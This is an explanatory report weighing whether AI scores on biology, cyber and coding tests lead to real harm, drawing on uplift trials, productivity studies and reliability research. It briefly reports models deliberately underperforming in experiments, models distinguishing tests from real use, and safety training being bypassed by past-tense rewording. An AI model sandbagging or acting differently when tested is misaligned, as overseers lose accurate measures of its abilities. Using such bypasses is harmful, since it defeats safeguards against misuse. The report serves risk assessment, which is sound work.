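# Whether measured AI capability translates into real-world harm

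## What a capability test measures, and the steps from a score to a harm

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies and some governments test new AI systems for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as advising on work with pathogens, breaking into computer networks or persuading people to hand over their savings. The systems now match or outperform human experts on many of these tests. Some people who accept the scores expect attacks and frauds to become more frequent and more destructive. Others think that many steps separate a high score from an actual harm, and that most of those steps are as hard as they ever were.

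In biology, test scores and practical results have differed sharply. In 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research by over 100 experts. That summer, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks attempting tasks that together model the making of a virus. Half had AI models, including o3, and half had only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found no significant difference between the groups, with 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completing the core tasks.

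The virology score held up in repeated testing. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) ran 27 large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) on eight sets of biology questions, ten times each. On the text-only part of one set, the Virology Capabilities Test, the best score rose more than fourfold between models released in late 2022 and those released in April 2025, when o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists. The test result and the trial result both need explaining, starting with what each measures.

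### What the score stands for

A capability test measures what an AI system can do under set conditions. Many are fixed sets of questions, called benchmarks. Others give the system a simulated task, such as attacking a mock network. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) write that benchmarks capture first-order effects, meaning the system's immediate output and how often it is correct. Second-order effects are what people do with that output and what results. In their view, the biggest weakness of benchmarks is that they leave out how people interpret and act on the output.

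A test score can misrepresent even the ability it is supposed to measure. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, describes how this happens. A model may have seen the test questions in its training data. The best models may also score so close together that small differences mean little; one analysis cited in the survey found high or very high bunching on 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. And few researchers report how uncertain their scores are. In another review, 16% of 445 benchmark articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

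Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that performance on pre-release tests does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world. They trace it to three limitations.

- Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they claim to measure. Multiple-choice questions, for example, let a model reach the right answer by a shortcut.
- A good measurement may still fail to predict behaviour in use. In one study they cite, developers tuned language models to sound warm, and the warm versions became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores hardly differed from those of the more reliable versions.
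- Nobody can foresee every use. Researchers have got past a model's safety training just by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

The evaluation gap runs in both directions, so a low score can mislead as badly as a high one. Bengio and colleagues say that tests often seem to overstate practical usefulness, but testers can also fail to draw out all that a model can do. In cybersecurity, outside groups have reportedly obtained more from some models than pre-release tests had shown, by building extra software around them. Models have also deliberately underperformed in experiments, and it has become more common for them to distinguish a test from real use.

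### Uplift, and how a trial measures it

A benchmark tests a model without a human user. To learn what a person gains from AI, researchers measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the best tools they would otherwise use, usually the internet. The baseline matters a great deal because a novice can already do a fair amount with a search engine and a video site.

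The clearest way to measure AI's effect is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets AI. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of their volunteers to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. Volunteers who are deft, patient or already knowledgeable should then be split roughly equally between the groups, so if one group does better by more than luck would explain, AI is the likely cause.

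Four of the 77 participants with AI completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. Dividing the AI group's success rate by the other group's gives a risk ratio of 0.79, meaning the AI group's rate was about a fifth lower. So few people succeeded that two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the result. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If researchers repeated the trial many times and computed an interval each time, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances of success to about a quarter or multiplying them by about two and a half.

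Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. Far fewer did in either group, which reduced the power. They later calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Odds are successes divided by failures, so from a base of 6.6%, doubling the odds means that about 12% succeed, and tripling them means about 17%. If AI had nearly doubled the number of novices who finished, the trial would therefore have missed it about two times in three. The ratio the researchers had planned for, a little over two, still lies inside the interval, so the result supports "no significant difference" but not the much stronger claim of "no difference".

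### What AI adds to the risk

Uplift concerns a person and a task, while marginal risk is the risk to society that AI adds to what already exists without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) did much to popularize the idea of marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They asked how much models that anyone can download and alter increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models, or older technologies such as web search, already allow.

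Kapoor and colleagues' method has six parts. An analyst names the threat and who would carry it out, establishes how large the risk already is, lists existing defences, looks for evidence that the models add to the risk, considers how easily defenders could respond to the added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues compared seven earlier studies of misuse with this list and found six incomplete. They added that an incomplete study may still be sound, but it does not by itself show that the risk to society has increased.

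They reached different conclusions about marginal risk in two of their own examples. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because a freely available model tuned on one person's pictures let non-experts do what had once taken skill with photo-editing software, and good defences were hard to find. They judged it low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long had tools for that and defenders could use AI as well. This second judgment, from February 2024, rested on three stated assumptions: that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved. Two years later, Bengio and colleagues wrote that it was uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

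Uplift and marginal risk can also differ in size. AI may help a swindler write a much better email, but the marginal risk is small if a spam filter stops it anyway. Even a slight uplift may create substantial marginal risk if it reaches a million people, a few of whom mean harm.

### The steps in between

For a person to do large-scale harm with the help of AI, at least six things have to happen.

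1. The model can do the task, at least under test conditions.
2. A person can get that ability out of the model. This means asking useful questions, getting past any safeguards and noticing when the answer is wrong.
3. The plan works in practice, with real materials, real networks or real victims.
4. Someone who wants to do harm adopts the tool, in preference to older methods or to doing nothing.
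5. Defences fail, whether these are filters, police, software patches or vaccines.
6. The damage is large.

Capability tests measure what a model can do and little else. Trials with human participants can also measure what people can do with the model in practice, but they usually use a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task because laws, treaties and ordinary caution rule out the real one. Almost no experiments measure adoption, defences or damage. The evidence on those steps comes from incident reports, court cases and company disclosures, which seldom establish whether AI changed the outcome.

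The list assumes a human who wants to cause the harm. When an AI system acts on its own, its tendencies take the place of the human's motives. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a demonstration that a system can complete a task is weak evidence of when it will attempt the task or how reliably it will succeed.

Optimists, in the sense used here, accept the test gains but doubt that they will lead to large-scale harm soon. They think that AI mostly eases the early steps and that the outcome depends on the later ones. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, grants that a language model speeds up research and planning, but argues that the rest of the work is physical, manual and particular to each organism. That work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice or from a teacher and can hardly put into words. A step that AI does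 not make easier and that limits the whole process is called a bottleneck. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue more generally that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts, because technologies take time to spread.

Pessimists think the test gains are good evidence that large-scale harm is becoming more likely. They can accept that bottlenecks exist, but they argue that these are weakening. Models can already supply some of the practical expertise that people could once get only by working in a lab, and can troubleshoot over video and audio during the work. Users are also becoming more skilled at getting help from them. A trial of one summer's models is weak evidence about the next summer's. Pessimists also argue that evidence of harm comes only after the harm has occurred, so anyone who waits for proof at the later steps gives up the chance to prevent it.

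This disagreement matters in practice because AI companies have tied their precautions to the early steps. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks. Under many of these, the company adds security, restricts access and monitors use if tests show that a model could meaningfully help novices make certain weapons. Several companies took such precautions that year without a positive finding. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, and OpenAI took a similar precaution with GPT-5. Optimists would expect these rules to sometimes delay useful research over a danger that stalls at a later step, while pessimists would see the tests as one of the few warnings that come early enough to use.

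### Two calculations

Much of the dispute turns on simple arithmetic. Suppose that an attack needs seven steps, every one of which must succeed, and that each succeeds half the time. The chance that all seven succeed is

0.5^7 ≈ 0.008, or 0.8%.

Olvera uses this example, and concludes that help with some of the steps leaves the overall odds extremely low. Now let AI raise three of the seven from 50% to 90%. The chance becomes

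0.9^3 × 0.5^4 ≈ 0.046, or 4.6%.

With AI's help, the attack is nearly six times as likely to succeed, but it still fails more than 95 times in 100. Even perfect help with those three steps could raise the chance of success no higher than 0.5^4, or about 6%. The multiplier comes only from the steps that AI improved (1.8 × 1.8 × 1.8 ≈ 5.8), so it would be the same if the other four were a hundred times harder. A statement such as "AI makes an attack six times as likely to succeed" therefore means little without the original probability.

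The other calculation concerns repetition. If an attempt has a 1% chance of success and people make 100 attempts, each independent of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

Putting the two together shows how far the answer depends on the number of people who try.

| Independent attempts | Chance of at least one success at 0.8% each | Chance of at least one success at 4.6% each |
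|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| 10 | 8% | 37% |
| 100 | 54% | 99% |

These calculations are illustrations. No one has measured the seven probabilities, and both results depend heavily on the assumption of independence. In practice, an attacker who is good at one step tends to be good at the others. If half of all attackers succeed at each step 80% of the time and the other half 20%, the average per step is still 50%, but the average chance of completing all seven is about 10%, because the skilled half succeeds about 21% of the time. Repeated tries matter even more. If an attacker can try each 50% step three times, the chance of completing all seven rises from 0.8% to 39%. Olvera would reply that second tries are hard to make in secret work, because materials spoil, equipment breaks, and calling in a repair technician risks discovery.

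With repeated attempts, by contrast, dependence lowers the chance that at least one succeeds. If the 1% reflects doubt about whether the method works for anyone, a hundred people who try it will very likely all fail, and the chance of at least one success stays close to 1%.

The calculation for a hundred attempts also assumes that people will make that many. It suits fraud, because fraudsters make far more than a hundred attempts in a day and each costs them almost nothing. A biological attack takes long preparation, and few groups have ever tried one, so an optimist can fairly doubt that there would be a hundred attempts. A pessimist can fairly reply that the number may itself depend on how easy AI makes the work look.

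## Test scores and productivity at work: how far the comparison with harm holds

People who plan attacks rarely disclose how many attempts they make or whether AI helped. Useful work is much better documented. Software developers, for example, log nearly every change they make, so researchers can follow AI's contribution from the first line of code to the finished product. They have found large gains at the start of that process and much smaller ones at the end. Optimists infer that if well-funded companies struggle to turn capable AI into results, criminals and terrorists should struggle too. That argument depends on attackers needing the same things from AI as employers do.

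### Timing developers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, run by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR recruited 16 programmers who had contributed to their large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and each of the 246 tasks was randomly assigned to be done with or without the option of using AI. Defining the tasks beforehand avoided a problem with several earlier studies, which had counted lines of code or changes submitted. AI can inflate those numbers without anyone getting more done.

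The developers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%, and outside experts in economics and machine learning predicted a cut of nearly 40%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found some evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI. They knew their projects so well that AI had little to add. The projects were also large and complex, averaging over a million lines of code. The AI was unreliable, and the developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. It also lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. Becker and colleagues cautioned that AI might well speed up work on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

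In August 2025 METR started a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial and by 4% for the newcomers. Both confidence intervals included zero, ranging from 38% faster to 9% slower for the returning developers and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the newcomers.

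METR regards these figures as unreliable and probably too low, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that AI helps most. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and one completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. Others worked on something else while an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) did the task, so they found it hard to say how long it had taken.

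Some of this selection had already affected the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, one participant recalled holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to attempt without AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis, later tried to estimate what the second trial had missed. Using assumptions that deliberately favoured AI, it estimated a speed-up of about 20%.

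METR is changing the design and is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, tasks that it sets itself, and trials that assign each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. The last option would stop developers from choosing which tasks to submit, but it would deter even more developers who dislike working without AI.

The 19% slowdown that METR measured therefore applies to the AI tools of early 2025, used by experienced developers on code they knew very well. METR thinks developers probably gain more from AI now. The finding about self-assessment is more durable, since even after weeks of experience the developers believed AI had sped them up.

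### From code to product to profit

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues usually review before merging them into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

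Some of that increase reflects trends across the whole company. To isolate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after taking up AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. But the tools were not assigned at random, and two stricter methods gave increases of roughly 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with practice.

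The company was also an unusually favourable place for AI. It put no limit on its developers' use of the tools, and He and colleagues treat its results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code begun since 2022. In older code the estimated increase was 12%, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. That fits METR's earlier finding among experienced developers.

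A pull request is still several steps from a finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who took up AI tools with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table gives its estimates for developers who had adopted every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended.

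| Stage of production | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues then looked at four large software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new applications rose overall, but total use of new applications during their first three months did not increase in any of the four. The new applications may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The data cannot show which.

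The evidence on profit is weaker, because it comes from survey respondents' opinions. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people for the consultancy McKinsey, in which 37% attributed at least some of their organisation's operating profit to AI. In the previous survey the figure was 39%, according to IT Brief Australia. Over the same year, the share of respondents at large companies who reported using AI agents at scale rose from 27% to 40%.

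Yet 80% of respondents said that AI had made them personally more productive. The developers in METR's study had said the same while AI was slowing them down. METR (2026) warned, when introducing its own survey, that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. Another weakness of the profit figure is that it counts how many respondents see any effect, so it could stay flat while companies that already profit from AI profit more. However, the share reporting a large effect was also flat, at about 6%.

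### Why the gains shrink

The tests are part of the explanation. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source projects, counts a problem as solved if the AI's code passes automated checks. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined whether the people who run such projects would accept the code. Four of them, from three projects, reviewed 296 AI contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. They would have rejected roughly half of the contributions that had passed, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions.

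METR does not interpret this as a fixed limit on what AI can do. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike a human, had no chance to revise their work after criticism. Automated checks can also be too harsh. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that a check written for one solution may reject another that works equally well.

Scores are much lower when human judges assess whole projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance jobs in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. An agent succeeds only if evaluators rate its work at least as good as a paid professional's. When the index began, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the 240 projects. Eight months later, in July 2026, the top score had risen to 16.1%, achieved by Anthropic's Fable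 5, and the next best model scored 8.3%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

Code that works must still pass review. At the company He and colleagues studied, pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company responded by handing much of the reviewing to software. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, although this measure would miss many defects. AI-written code may also take longer to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which humans went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on code written by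 people.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of weak links. Each stage combines the output of the stage before with new human effort, and a surplus of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. Economists express this as an elasticity of substitution, which is zero if neither input can replace the other at all. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25. For a single stage that gives equal weight to code (X) and human effort (H), the formula is

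output = (½ × X^−3 + ½ × H^−3)^(−1/3)

When X and H are both 1, output is 1. If AI multiplies the code (X) by 2.8 and human effort (H) stays the same, output rises by 24%. If AI supplies an unlimited amount of code, output rises by 26%. The equal weights are this report's illustrative assumption, and the full model has several stages, some of which AI also helps with directly. But the calculation shows how soon further gains in code-writing add little to output when people still have to do the rest. Optimists make the same argument about biology, with attack plans in place of code and laboratory work in place of human effort.

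### Capability and reliability

Companies keep people in these later stages partly because they cannot depend on AI to behave the same way twice. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) separate an agent's reliability from its accuracy, or average success rate. They draw on fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers want to know how a system fails as well as how often. They ask whether an agent gives the same result on repeated runs, copes with reworded instructions and technical faults, and can tell when it is likely to be wrong. They also ask how bad its mistakes are.

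One study tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general research tasks and simulated customer service, running each task five times. Accuracy rose considerably over that period, while overall reliability improved only a little. Newer models' stated confidence matched their success rates better, and they broke fewer rules in the customer service tasks, but they remained inconsistent from one run to the next. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, so other tasks or set-ups could give different results.

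An agent's consistency score on a task is (2p − 1)^2, where p is the share of runs in which it solves the task, and its overall score is the average over all tasks. It scores 1 on a task it always solves or always fails, and 0 on a task it solves half the time. An agent with 50% accuracy could therefore score 1 overall if it always solves the same half of the tasks, or 0 if it solves every task in half of its runs.

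| Agent | Consistency | Tasks solved at least once in five runs | Tasks solved in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same half of the tasks | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Solves every task half the time, at random | 0 | 97% | 3% |

An employer would prefer the first agent, because it can give that agent the tasks it always solves and leave the rest to people. Someone who needs a task to work only once, and can retry without penalty, would prefer the second. The inconsistency that discourages companies from relying on AI may therefore hinder attackers much less. This is an inference, because Rabanser and colleagues did not study deliberate attacks.

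Coding assistants have spread widely despite their errors because a person checks the output before it takes effect. An agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant, but unacceptable if it works without supervision.

### How attackers differ from employers

Employers hold AI's work to standards that attackers can often ignore. Becker and colleagues found early evidence that, on some of the projects in their trial, AI agents working alone could often get the core of a programming task right but typically fell short on documentation, style and the tests that should accompany the code. A criminal who needs a program to work only once needs none of these, although a project that must last for years needs them all. The share of code that passes automated checks may therefore be a better guide to misuse than the share that a careful maintainer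 would accept.

John Burn-Murdoch, a data journalist at the *Financial Times*, argued in 2026 that AI can be dangerous at a lower level of capability than it needs to be useful. A system that gives one customer in a hundred the right answer is worthless to a business, but a fraudulent message that fools one recipient in a hundred could be very profitable. If he is right, AI could become dangerous well before it has a visible effect on company profits, and the flat figures from McKinsey would be little reassurance.

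But his argument assumes that a failed attempt has little consequence for the attacker, which is true of fraud but not of secret laboratory work. It does not always hold for cyber-attacks either, since an intruder who sets off an alarm may lose access to the whole network. If an attack has many steps and a mistake at any of them exposes the attacker, AI must be reliable at every step the attacker cannot check. AI may then have to be more reliable to be dangerous than to be useful in an ordinary office, where people can catch a mistake and correct it the next day.

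Retrying also helps only if the attacker can recognise success. Programmers can run their code and often see at once whether it works, but someone growing a virus may wait a long time for a result and still not know which step went wrong. The AI's own judgment may not be a reliable substitute, since on the research tasks that Rabanser and colleagues used, newer models were not noticeably better at distinguishing their correct answers from their wrong ones.

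Attackers have far less support than the company that He and colleagues studied. Its developers had coworkers and all the AI they could use, yet the company took ten months to double its output, and much of the gain came with practice. A small group working in secret cannot advertise for staff or ask a supplier for advice, and the law may bar it from buying what it needs. The comparison understates the optimists' case on this point, because companies had these advantages and still saw most of their early gains disappear before the final product.

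Yet people who program less may also gain more from AI. Demirer and colleagues found larger effects among less active developers. At He and colleagues' company, managers, many of whom had written little code before, raised their output by 86% when they started using AI, compared with 27% to 42% for most engineers. A group without a programmer may therefore benefit more than a company with hundreds, though AI cannot supply the group with a laboratory or a controlled material.

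Even a reduced gain can matter. If AI increased the number of successful frauds by 30%, as it did software releases, many more people would lose money. Productivity studies also report averages, which are weak evidence of what the most capable people can do, and one such person might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

The comparison can also lead people to mistake a delay for a barrier. METR's estimates moved from a slowdown to a probable speed-up in about a year, and success on the Remote Labor Index rose even faster. An optimist could answer that final use and profit have hardly changed, even though the tools have improved greatly, and that attackers must first choose to adopt the tools.

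The comparison therefore works best for biological attacks, where failure is a serious setback, feedback is slow and much of the work is physical. It is weakest for fraud, where attempts take little effort and the victim's response quickly shows whether a trick has worked. Cyber-attacks share features with both. An attacker's code doesn't have to pass review and often gives quick feedback. But the target is usually someone else's large, complicated and poorly documented system, and AI helped the developers in METR's study least in that kind of setting.

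## Biology on paper: do people plan and answer better with AI?

A biological attack begins with reading and planning. Most studies of AI and biological weapons cover only this stage, because researchers can study it cheaply and without handling a pathogen. In these studies, models answer hard biology questions better than experts do, and people usually answer better with AI than without it. It is much less clear whether people given AI write plans that would work.

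### The Virology Capabilities Test

Developers commonly report scores on the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025) from SecureBio, a Massachusetts non-profit. According to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and the test-taker must say what went wrong or what to do next. The questions cover knowledge that matters in the laboratory but is hard to find on the web, and exclude explicitly hazardous material.

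Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions from their own specialities, even with internet access. The score is low partly because each question lists four to ten statements, and test-takers get credit only if they mark every true statement and no false ones. Guessing would succeed about 6% of the time with four statements and 0.1% with ten.

Suppose that someone judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of getting a seven-statement question completely right is

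0.8^7 ≈ 0.21, or 21%.

At 92% accuracy per statement, the chance of judging all seven correctly is 0.92^7 ≈ 56%, close to the best models' current scores. The models' lead is real, but under these assumptions it means that they misjudge one statement in twelve, compared with one in five for an expert.

OpenAI's o3 scored 44% in 2025. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the developer's document describing the model's tests) reports a score of 58% in September 2026. Claude Mythos Preview had already scored 57% that April, so Anthropic's best scores have hardly changed since. Even a change of testing software can reverse the order of two models. When Anthropic updated its software, Claude Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%.

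Models that anyone can download are not far behind. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 of them on the text-only questions of a revised version of the test. The best scored 56.4%, while experts scored 21.1%. This matters for misuse because users can remove the safeguards from models they download.

### Two early trials

In early 2024 two organisations published studies of whether AI helped people plan a biological attack. Mouton, Lucas and Guest, of the research institute RAND, ran a red-team study, in which participants play the attacker. Their 36 participants ranged from novices to experts and wrote plans using either the internet alone or the internet and one of two AI models. Plans scored slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with the other, but neither difference was statistically significant. The participants used the public versions of the models,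 which often refused to help, so the null result could mean that the models lacked useful knowledge or only that the refusals kept participants from getting it.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* describes a randomised trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each group, OpenAI randomly assigned people to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. To avoid refusals, it gave the experts assigned to GPT-4 a research-only version with weaker safeguards.

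Graders marked the answers out of ten. Experts with AI scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 higher on completeness than experts without it. Students with AI scored 0.25 and 0.41 points higher. None of these differences was statistically significant. With only about 25 people in each arm, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect, and nobody knew how many points on this scale would make an attack more likely. OpenAI presented the method as a possible "tripwire", a signal that a model needed more caution and further testing.

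Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. They tested models from before the large rise in virology scores that Justen recorded.

### Novices with a choice of models

A later study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect. The researchers, mostly from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that tests models and supplies training data, gave 57 biology novices problems from eight tests. Ten had no scientific background and answered sets of questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and usually did one long task each, with or without AI. Participants with AI could consult several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

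Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly 3.5 times as high. The gain on the Virology Capabilities Test was larger.

| Who took the Virology Capabilities Test | Average score |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | 5% |
| Expert virologists with the internet | 22% |
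| Novices with AI models of 2025 | 28% |
| o3 alone | 44% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 alone | 58% |

Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On the fourth, in molecular biology, they scored 25% and experts scored 33%, while the best model alone scored 49%. On that test and most of the others, the novices would have scored higher by copying a good model's answers. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

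The study therefore partly measures the models again, with a person passing on their answers. Optimists can fairly object that copying an answer is not a skill anyone could use in a laboratory. Pessimists see the result as a lower limit, because people will learn to use the models better. About 90% of the novices gave no sign that safeguards had hindered them, a marked change from the refusals in the RAND study.

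AI did not help novices with a long virology design task, which resembled real planning more than the question sets did. Those with AI averaged 53% and those without it 58%, a difference small enough to be chance. Both groups received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of AI's advantage, since nobody had to find the right source. If so, much of AI's help on written tasks may be in finding and explaining published work. The test was also flawed, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

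The study has other weaknesses. Most of the question-set results come from ten people, who alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed rather than random order, though comparing each person with themselves does remove differences in ability. Everyone also knew whether they had AI, which may have affected their effort and confidence.

### Developers' trials with biologists

Novices may not be the people AI helps most, and few developers have published trials with participants of any skill level. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers in July 2025 and listed one trial by Anthropic and none by the other six. It did not count OpenAI's 2024 study. Anthropic's trial had groups of only eight to ten people, who spent up to two days on a plan.

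Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, describes a trial with PhD-level biologists who had no experience with weapons. They had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders scored each protocol out of 96 points and checked it for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
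|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than six biologists who had only the internet. One account reports that the AI group earned 64% of the points and the internet group 37%, but *Section 2*, a summary of the card, puts the internet group at 27%. The card also includes an internet group from the earlier trial, which may explain the difference.

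None of the participants produced a complete protocol, and even the best attempt had two critical failures. Anthropic had said beforehand that it would consider an average below 1.8 critical failures notable. Biologists with Opus 4.6 had more critical failures than those with the older Opus 4.5. However, the groups were small and the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over an extra day, so the difference may not reflect the models at all.

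In a second trial, ten PhD-level biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic attack. Graders found no plan that was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed, and they saw no clear advance over earlier models. In June, Anthropic reported a similar exercise in which five teams of three used Claude Mythos 5. The teams rated the model's help as moderate or greater for most steps and lowest for acquisition and production, but every plan still had critical gaps.

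AI looked more impressive in a harmless exercise in the same Anthropic card. Six biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using AI, designed a way to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the three pairs with a general microbiologist outperformed all three pairs with a plant disease specialist. The pairs took 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

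Anthropic repeated the exercise in September with Mythos 5.1 and five pairs. This time the specialists did slightly better, although the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart. With so few pairs, chance could explain the order in both exercises. Neither exercise included a group without AI, so the graders could only estimate the time saved. Still, the two exercises suggest that AI can make up for much of the difference between a general biologist and a specialist in writing a plan.

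Reflection AI asked 20 people without scientific backgrounds to spend five hours planning the reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus. Ten used the company's own Beam model and ten used Kimi K3, a rival model that anyone can download. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but most of that gap came from one person with Kimi who scored 56.

Reflection AI concluded that neither model materially helps novices. The trial had no internet-only group, so it could not measure how much either model helped, though the many scores of zero show that most participants made no progress even with AI. The score of 56 is harder to dismiss, because one high score in ten is compatible with a true rate of high scores anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, and a pessimist cares more about the most capable users than about the median user.

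### Why a better plan is disputed evidence

A protocol followed exactly will fail whether it contains two fatal errors or six. Optimists can therefore accept that AI improves plans but deny that it has made an attack more likely. Pessimists would answer that people correct plans as they work, and a plan with fewer errors needs fewer corrections. How much it helps to start with fewer errors depends on how easily someone in the laboratory can find and fix them, which no written exercise tests. In the 2025 laboratory trial, models that had outperformed experts on written tests gave novices no significant advantage.

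Graders also mark what is on the page, so a score can change for reasons unrelated to whether a plan would work. Claude Mythos 5 scored 77% on one long virology task, four points below Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers that skipped small steps worth marks, rather than to weaker knowledge. Anthropic also plans to retire an automated DNA-design test because it can pass designs that would not work and reject some that might.

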